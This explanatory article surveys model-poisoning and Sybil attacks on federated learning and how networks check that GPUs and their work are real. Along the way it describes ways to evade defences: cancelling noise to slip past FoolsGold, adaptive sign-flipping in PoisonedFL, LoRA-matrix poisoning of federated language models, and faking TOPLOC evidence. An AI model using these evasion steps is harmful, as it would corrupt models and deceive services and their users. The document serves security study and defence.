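MPAF's direction reverses for any weight that passes its target, so some of the damage cancels out between rounds. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) reports that, in tests on handwritten digits, more than 35% of the directions reversed from one round to the next for most of the training. The paper introduces a stronger attack, PoisonedFL, which chooses at random whether to push each weight up or down and keeps that direction in every round. If the model stops moving that way, the attacker infers that the server is filtering out the fake devices and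 makes their updates smaller. The attack broke eight defences on five datasets. The researchers also designed a check for fake devices that always push the same way, and got past it by reversing a few directions at random in each round.

### Krum and the limits of a majority

Robust aggregation rules are designed to limit the influence of unusual updates. The simplest takes the median, or middle value. In the example with 90 updates of +1 and 10 of −9, the median is +1, so the attack has no effect.

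Honest updates are never identical, however, and an attacker can exploit the differences. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1. If two attackers send −4 and −2, the median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates rather than single weights. Suppose n devices take part and the server expects at most f of them to be malicious. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 closest updates and adds up the squares of their distances. It then uses only the update with the lowest total. A malicious update far from the honest ones gets a high total, and so does one that relies on a few distant accomplices.

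The proof that this works requires

n ≥ 2f + 3

With 90 honest devices and f fakes, the total n is 90 + f, so the condition holds for up to 87 fakes. With 88 fakes there are 178 devices, but the rule requires at least 179, so the guarantee no longer applies. With 89, failure is practically certain. The server then adds up the distances from each update to its 88 closest neighbours, and each of 89 identical fakes has 88 exact copies, so its total is zero.

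A better formula cannot do much about this. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Krum to tolerate any number of attackers below half, which it describes as the best possible limit. Here that raises the number of fakes tolerated from 87 to 89, so an attacker who can register devices for free can defeat either version by adding a 90th.

Krum can fail much earlier, because its proof also requires honest updates to be very similar. For 100 devices with ten attackers, the formula requires a typical honest update to differ from the true average by less than about 5% of that average's length. Phones whose owners write about different things are unlikely to meet this condition. *Fall of Empires* proves that, under certain conditions, Krum can choose a harmful update even when the number of attackers is within its limit. The attackers send a small,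 reversed copy of the average honest update, and this copy lies close to the centre of the group. This requires knowing the honest updates, so it is harder for an attacker who has only fake devices.

Krum also discards most of the honest updates. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues trained an image classifier on 1,000 devices with different data and no attacker. Averaging all the updates reached 86.6% accuracy, but Krum reached only 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which chooses several updates and averages them, reached 86.2%.

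### FoolsGold: looking for copies

Fung and colleagues wanted a defence that did not need an honest majority. They reasoned that fakes with a common goal would send more similar updates than honest devices with different data. Their defence, FoolsGold, works as follows:

1. Add up all the updates each device has sent so far.
2. Compare the directions of these totals for every pair of devices, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
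3. Give each device a weight of 1 minus its highest similarity to any other device.
4. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 1, then push low ones towards 0 and high ones towards 1.

Suppose each fake has a similarity of 0.99 to another fake, and no honest device has a similarity above 0.2 to any other. Each fake gets a weight of 0.01 and each honest device 0.8, or 0.0125 and 1 after rescaling. Together, 990 fakes would still count as much as about 12 honest devices, but pushing low weights to zero removes the fakes' influence.

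In the most extreme test, 990 fake devices attacked a digit-recognition model that ten honest devices were training. FoolsGold stopped the attack and kept accuracy high. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold ran without its final push towards 0 and 1. Multi-Krum failed once fakes made up more than a third of the devices, even though the researchers supplied the number of fakes. It often removed honest devices because their updates varied more than those of the fakes.

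FoolsGold looks for similar updates, so it does worst against a single attacker, whose update has no match. An attacker with several fakes can exploit the same weakness by making their updates look different. For example, one fake can add random noise to its update while another subtracts the same noise, so the two look unrelated but their sum is unchanged. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the most important weights, where noise would interfere with the attack. An attacker can still have each fake send a harmful update only when it does not look too similar to the others, and a harmless one otherwise. At the most cautious setting Fung and colleagues describe, this took at least ten fakes for every honest device with data on the targeted category. Needing that many fakes is a much smaller obstacle when they are free than when each one costs money.

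Similar honest devices cause the opposite problem. Suppose several cameras watch the same road and their updates have a similarity of 0.9, while the fakes are made to look unrelated. The cameras get a weight of 0.1 and the fakes get 1, and the last step reduces the cameras' weight to zero. Fung and colleagues did not see a failure this bad. In their tests, random variation in training kept honest devices distinguishable even when they drew on the same kind of data, and fewer than 1% of the attempted errors succeeded. But they tested at most 50 honest devices, and in one experiment FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest one.

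FoolsGold also requires the server to see each device's update. It therefore cannot work with secure aggregation, which some services use to protect users' privacy by revealing only the sum of the updates.

### Would a real service have enough attackers?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, argued that most of this research assumes far too many malicious devices. Published attacks typically assumed that the attacker controlled at least 20% of devices. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% would mean taking over 250 million phones. The researchers considered 0.01% of devices realistic for attackers who break into devices and send arbitrary updates, and 0.1% for those who only tamper with the data on them.

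They then tested attacks at these levels. With plain averaging, breaking into 0.01% of devices reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%. For handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of ten percentage points in its introduction but about two in its results for the same attack. With any of three robust rules, including simple clipping, the loss was at most 1%.

Random selection explains much of this. If the server picks 50 devices per round and 0.01% are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker, and the model can recover in between. Cao and Gong object that a single bad update near the end of training could still ruin the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues would have missed this in their tests because they scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A service could undo the damage by going back to an earlier version,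 but only if it tests its model after every round.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the sceptics. The researchers repeated well-known attacks under more practical conditions and found that their success became unstable and depended heavily on the dataset. In their example, a server picks ten out of 100 devices each round, and an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious devices into a round.

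Chen and colleagues also found that few platforms have adopted the defences. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they list, 11 offer no protection against malicious updates. They list averaging as the only aggregation rule for most of the platforms meant for real deployments.

### Do cheap fakes change the numbers?

The shares of malicious devices that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose as realistic apply to hijacked devices. They explicitly assume that the service is protected against Sybil attacks, and say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. MPAF therefore doesn't refute their results, but it shows how much they depend on this assumption.

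An attacker can register fake devices instead of breaking into real ones. In the example from Chen and colleagues, adding about 245 fakes to the 100 real devices gives the attacker the same 71% share as compromising 71 of the real ones. Random selection offers little protection because it picks fakes in proportion to their number. The MPAF attack worked about as well when the server picked 1% of devices per round as when it used them all.

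Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, estimated what different attackers would pay. They assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 on the black market and that only one in 100 has the right app and real data. They also tested a hybrid attack, which takes data from a few real devices, uses an image generator to make similar data, and gives it to fake devices. The table shows the attacks in which 20% of all devices were malicious and the server used the median. The model sorted photographs into ten categories, so guessing would score 10%.

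| Attacker | Real devices taken over | Fakes | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.78% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.29% |
| Hybrid | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.49% |
| Hijacked devices only | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.61% |

Fake devices created with a single real device did almost as much damage as 200 hijacked devices, at about an eightieth of the cost. The prices are assumptions, but the gap would remain large even if they were several times too low or too high.

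The low cost of fake devices matters most in small and open systems. With plain averaging, a 1% share of fakes means 50 emulated phones for a service with 5,000 users, which one person could probably run. For a service with a billion users, it means ten million accounts, and registering that many unnoticed is difficult however much the attacker spends. *XFED* (2026) puts the usual requirement at about 20% of devices, or 200,000 in a system with a million, and notes that checks on new devices can limit the use of fakes.

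Researchers disagree about how easily fake devices can join the largest services. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a laptop to imitate phones in the training of Gboard, Google's keyboard. Mozaffari and colleagues say that large numbers of fakes cannot get into Gboard or Siri, but they rely on Shejwalkar and colleagues for this and did not test it. Cao and Gong simulated their fakes and did not try to enrol any in a real service. It is therefore reasonable to assume a low share of fakes in a service that checks its devices, but not in one where anybody can register.

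Some systems limit how many new devices can join each round, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025). This gives the operator time to notice an attack, but a patient attacker can register a few fakes at a time, much as Douceur's attacker passes tests one by one. Groups of banks or hospitals are safer because they usually have at most 100 members, who know each other and have signed contracts.

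### Language models

Companies can also use federated learning to adapt a language model to private text. To save bandwidth, each device usually trains only the two thin matrices of a LoRA correction, A and B. Their product determines how the model changes. In some systems, though, the devices send A and B separately, and the server checks each matrix but not the product.

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap for an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One honest device sends A = 1 and B = 1, and another sends A = −1 and B = −1, so both products are 1. An attacker who sends A = 1 and B = −1 uses only values that honest devices also sent, but the product is −1. The attack worked on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2 models and got past standard checks for unusual updates. It needs no training data and no coordination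 between the malicious devices, so it would suit fake devices well. A server could multiply the two matrices and check the product, but this would take more computation.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also finds that federated language models are highly vulnerable to malicious devices and that the usual statistical defences fail on LoRA updates. It proposes training a small classifier to recognise malicious updates. The classifier works only if the devices initialise their LoRA weights with the same random numbers used in the classifier's training. It also transfers poorly to other language models and may become less reliable during long training as normal updates change.

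### Which attacks need hardware?

Xu and colleagues list the Sybil attack among hardware attacks, but most of the attacks described here need no special hardware. The "devices" can be programs on one computer.

| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| MPAF or PoisonedFL | False accounts and the model that the server sends out |
| Mislabelled digits | False accounts and some wrongly labelled data |
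| Gradient Assembly Poisoning | At least one account that can send updates |
| Hybrid attack | False accounts, plus data from a few real devices or similar public data |
| Small, reversed copies of honest updates, against Krum | Knowledge of the honest devices' updates, and many accounts or hijacked devices |

*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a Sybil attack that uses artificial data, and criticises earlier ones for relying on data from real participants.

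An attacker needs physical devices if the server requires proof that each device is genuine, because an emulated phone should then fail the check. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a basic device at about $25. At that price, the attack with 251 fakes would cost about $6,300 instead of $251, and enough devices to equal 1% of a billion users would cost $250 million.

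## How can a network check that a device is real?

Requiring real hardware makes a Sybil attack expensive only if the server can distinguish a real device from a program imitating one. The server must also check that the device is the model its owner claims and that it did the work. None of these checks can replace the others, because a rented graphics card may be real but a cheaper model than advertised, a genuine H100 can return random numbers instead of a finished calculation, and a correct result can come from a different card than the registered one.

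### The false graphics cards at io.net

The marketplace io.net pays owners of graphics cards to rent them out. In March 2024 it launched a rewards programme, and the number of connected cards grew quickly. In April its staff noticed a spike of about 1.8 million fake cards trying to connect, according to a statement by its chief executive reported in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Outside critics had also noticed that io.net's figures for available cards were inconsistent.

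The attackers wanted the rewards, so they imitated the signals that real cards send to the network (CryptoRank, *Io.net CEO Details Recent Sybil Attack and New Security Measures*, 2024). Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that some people sold access to virtual cards, and that attackers used leaked user IDs to make non-existent cards appear in io.net's public listing.

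The listing had recently shown over half a million devices. After running tests, io.net counted 120,000 as verified, but attackers had inflated that number too. Its final count was about 12,000 real, active cards.

The company blocked the fakes, patched its software and began to show separate counts of connected devices and devices that had passed a computing test. None of the three outlets reports harm to anyone's training. Such harm was less likely than in federated learning, because io.net rents cards to separate customers and does not average the cards' updates into one model. All the counts come from io.net, which had an interest in reassuring customers and investors.

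Later reports of fake cards concern individual buyers, not networks. TweakTown's *GPU scam warning* (2025) describes sellers who polished the chip of an RTX 3090 and engraved it as the more expensive RTX 4090. A repair technician said three of four RTX 4090s he received were fakes, according to SlashGear's *Worried Your Used NVIDIA RTX GPU Is Counterfeit?*. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* reported a fake RTX 4090 with a piece of plastic in place of the chip.

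An older fraud is more relevant to networks. PC Gamer's *GPU-Z will now tell you if the Nvidia graphics card you bought is a fake* describes how sellers rewrote the firmware of cheap cards during the cryptocurrency boom so that the cards reported the name of a better model. A network that identifies a card only by the name it reports would accept the fake as the better model.

### Keys and manufacturing differences

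A device can prove its identity in three steps:

1. Enrolment: before the device is sold, the manufacturer or another trusted party records something that only this chip can produce.
2. Challenge: the network sends the device a random number that it has not used before.
3. Response: the device combines the number with its secret and returns the answer, which the network checks against the record.

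The secret is often a private key built into the chip. The chip signs the random number with this key, and the network checks the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA's attestation works this way, and io.net's *Confidential Compute Attestation Overview* explains how customers can use it to confirm that the H200 cards they rent are genuine.

The secret can also come from the chip's physical structure. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between the wires and transistors of any two chips. A physical unclonable function (PUF) turns these differences into a response that is hard to reproduce on another chip. Some chips have special circuits for this, but *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen, 2015) found usable PUFs in NVIDIA graphics cards that had not been advertised as having them.

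*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tested a software-only version. Many parts of the GPU race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from one GPU to another. The challenge is a random seed that determines which threads take part and how long each waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the owner cannot replay an old answer.

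The test used 24 H200 cards, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. Eight of every ten runs were for enrolment. A single later run identified the right card 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, although with so few cards the true figure could be as low as 98.5%. Each run took about 2.9 seconds.

The test involved finding the closest match among 24 enrolled cards. A real network must also reject cards it has never enrolled, which is a different task. Tee and Happel had not yet tested whether the fingerprints stay stable as cards age, heat up or move to another building.

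The test was meant to verify a card's location from how quickly it answers, but the long running time makes this difficult. An owner who made the calculation 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go there and back, so the owner could move the card roughly 2,900 kilometres away and still answer on time.

| Attack | Key built into the chip | Manufacturing differences |
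|---|---|---|
| Cloning | A copy of the circuit lacks the key | A physical copy has its own differences, but a program may learn to predict the original's answers |
| Theft | Anyone who extracts the key can answer from any machine | The chip stores no key, but a thief who copies the enrolment records has the answers to those challenges |
| One owner with many genuine devices | Every device passes | Every device passes |

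Cloning a PUF by predicting its responses is a practical concern. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks in which machine learning predicts them well enough to pass authentication. Stealing a key usually takes more equipment. Tee and Happel mention that ion beams and laser microscopes could be used, though the TEE.fail researchers extracted an Intel key much more cheaply.

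Neither method limits how many devices one person can own. If each identity needs its own chip, an attacker can't use one chip to pose as a thousand devices, but can still buy or rent a thousand chips. Checking devices therefore makes a Sybil attack more expensive, but it doesn't show that different people own the devices.

### Testing the model and its speed

A network can check which model a GPU is by measuring its behavior. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed how long each processing unit takes to read different parts of the GPU's memory. On a V100 the units formed no distinct groups. On an H200 they split into two groups of 66, and on a B200 into two groups of 74, with a delay of about 30 clock cycles for reads that cross between groups. A V100 presented as a B200 would not show the B200's two groups.

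The paper also reports 100% accuracy at telling two cards apart, but the cards were different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The result suggests that the method can check a card's model, but not that it can identify an individual card.

Timed puzzles test whether a card is as fast as its owner claims. The network sends a problem that is slow to solve but quick to check, such as finding a number whose hash starts with a certain number of zeros. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) ran such puzzles on an NVIDIA T4. The card took 19 seconds on average when idle, and 51.6 seconds when it was also running a language model with seven billion weights.

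Solving these puzzles depends on luck, so a single time reveals little. The times roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the chance of needing longer than t seconds is

e^(−t / average time)

With a limit of 60 seconds, an honest, idle card would fail about 4% of the time, or about once a day if the network tested it every hour. The busy card would pass 69% of the time. Averaging the times for 20 puzzles and setting the limit for that average at 31 seconds would reduce both error rates to about 2% or less, but the test would take an idle card over six minutes.

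io.net runs a test like this every hour. Its *Proof of Work* page says that the test normally loads a device for no more than 15 minutes, which could still be a quarter of its time, and that a correctly configured device will occasionally fail. The test also checks the card's memory, because two models can solve puzzles at similar speeds but have different amounts of memory.

Monfared and colleagues propose a memory test that uses less power. The network fills part of the card's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a hash that depends on that data. If the owner has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for other work, the answer arrives late.

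These tests show that a suitable card was available when the challenge arrived, but a dishonest owner can pass a test and then invent the results of the next job.

### Checking the work

The most direct check is for a second device to repeat the calculation. Repeating everything doubles the cost, so a network can check a random sample. If it repeats a share q of the tasks and a device cheats on m of them, the chance of catching it at least once is

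1 − (1 − q)^m

Checking 1% of tasks has a 95% chance of catching a device that cheats 300 times, but only a 1% chance of catching one that cheats once. Sampling therefore works well against an owner who wants to be paid for doing nothing, but badly against a saboteur who needs only one harmful update. It also fails if the second device, which does the checking, belongs to the same attacker, which is the problem Douceur described.

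Honest devices can also get different results from the same calculation. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 10,000 and −10,000 first, then 1, the total is 1. If it adds −10,000 and 1 first, it rounds −9,999 to −10,000, and adding 10,000 gives 0. Graphics cards add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the card model, the software and sometimes chance.

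For this reason, Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025), in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks*, rule out checks that require every bit to match. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method meant to make exact checks of training possible, partly by calculating at higher precision. Rounding differences can also help to show which model of card did a calculation. Monfared and colleagues cite evidence that these differences are consistent within a model of card and vary between models.

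TOPLOC, a method for checking text generation, accepts small differences. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, noticed that rounding mostly disturbs the small values inside a language model, while the largest stay nearly the same. The method works as follows:

1. While generating text, the device takes the last layer's output every 32 tokens and finds its 128 largest values.
2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, a formula that gives the right value at each position. Storing the polynomial takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the layer's full output over 32 tokens.
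3. The checker runs the claimed model on the finished text. This is much faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
4. The checker compares its own 128 largest values with the stored ones. It rejects the work if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

| What differed between the device and the checker | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
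|---|---|
| Type or number of cards | At most 20 |
| Software for one part of the calculation | At most 28 |
| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| The language model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC distinguished honest results from dishonest ones without error in these tests. However, Ong and colleagues set the limits after studying the errors in some of the same experiments, so the method might do worse on new hardware or models. For a model with 13 billion weights, TOPLOC added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds. Ong and colleagues compare this with zkLLM, which takes 986 seconds to create a mathematical proof of the calculation and 803 seconds to check it.

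A device can cheat TOPLOC by letting a small model write the text and then running the large model over it once to produce valid evidence. TOPLOC also has difficulty detecting slight changes to the weights or the prompt, and it separates 16-bit from 8-bit calculations by only a small margin.

The method also does not check training updates. In reinforcement learning, devices generate answers and the model then learns from them. The method could check the answers, but an attacker could still send a false update based on valid answers.

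Another approach is to measure a card's electrical current to identify what kind of work the card is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Detection stayed high against most ways of disguising training but fell to between 48% and 88% against a diluted form of LoRA training. A second test that looked for each weight update raised detection of this form to at least 98%. The method requires a probe attached to the card's power supply, so it suits inspections of data centres better than an open network of strangers.

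### Deposits and admission rules

Open networks combine several of these checks and add a penalty for failing them. The published rules of io.net and Chutes are useful examples, although neither network is a shared training project. io.net rents out cards, and Chutes pays anonymous owners to run finished models.

On io.net, an owner who wants certain rewards must deposit at least 200 IO, the network's own currency, for each card. More powerful cards require larger deposits, so a machine with eight H100s requires 16,000 IO. According to *IO Staking*, the company can take part of the deposit if the owner fakes a device, tampers with data or provides poor service. The owner has a month to appeal, and io.net must show its technical evidence.

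If a network checks 1% of tasks and takes the deposit of anyone it catches cheating, the deposit must be worth more than about 99 times the gain from one false task to make cheating unprofitable. An attacker who avoids detection gets the deposit back after a 14-day waiting period. Someone who wants to ruin a model rather than earn rewards may accept losing the deposit.

Chutes relies more on repeated checks. It times matrix multiplications on each card, asks for hashes of randomly chosen parts of the model's files, and removes any machine that fails or does not answer. The file check alone would not stop an owner who stores the right model but runs another, so Chutes also describes a check on each generated token. For some machines it requires attestation from Intel and NVIDIA, which TEE.fail shows how to fake. Chutes publishes no error rates for these checks.

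Chutes' instructions for owners require 95% of a graphics card's memory to be free during testing and a unique, fixed internet address for each server. They also exclude cards that the owner rents through certain marketplaces. Chutes pays for total computing time, so an owner gains nothing by splitting the same cards among several identities. This removes the motive behind the io.net fraud, but someone who wants many votes in a shared training run would still have a reason to create multiple identities.

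A training project could use the same mix of tests, deposits and random checks. It would still need a robust aggregation rule, because someone who owns real devices and has paid the deposits can send harmful updates.

### Privacy and open participation

A fingerprint that identifies a graphics card to one network can also identify it to others. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed how a website can do this through an ordinary browser. The site has the graphics chip draw many points at once and gives some of its processing units a slow calculation. The drawing takes as long as the slowest unit, so repeated timings reveal small differences in speed between units. Deleting cookies does not remove this fingerprint. Built-in keys can also be used to track a device if several services see the same one.

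Checking a device's work can expose even more private data. To repeat a phone's training step, a second device needs the phone's data, and keeping that data private is the main reason to use federated learning. TOPLOC's checker likewise needs the user's prompt and the model's answer. Recomputation therefore suits training on public data, while a keyboard app has to rely mostly on device identity and limits on each update.

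Strict admission rules also exclude honest people. Many home internet connections lack a fixed address, most consumer graphics cards cannot produce attestation reports, and a deposit favours owners with money to spare. A network can admit untested devices with little influence and give them more as they pass checks, but an attacker can gain the same influence by passing those checks over time.
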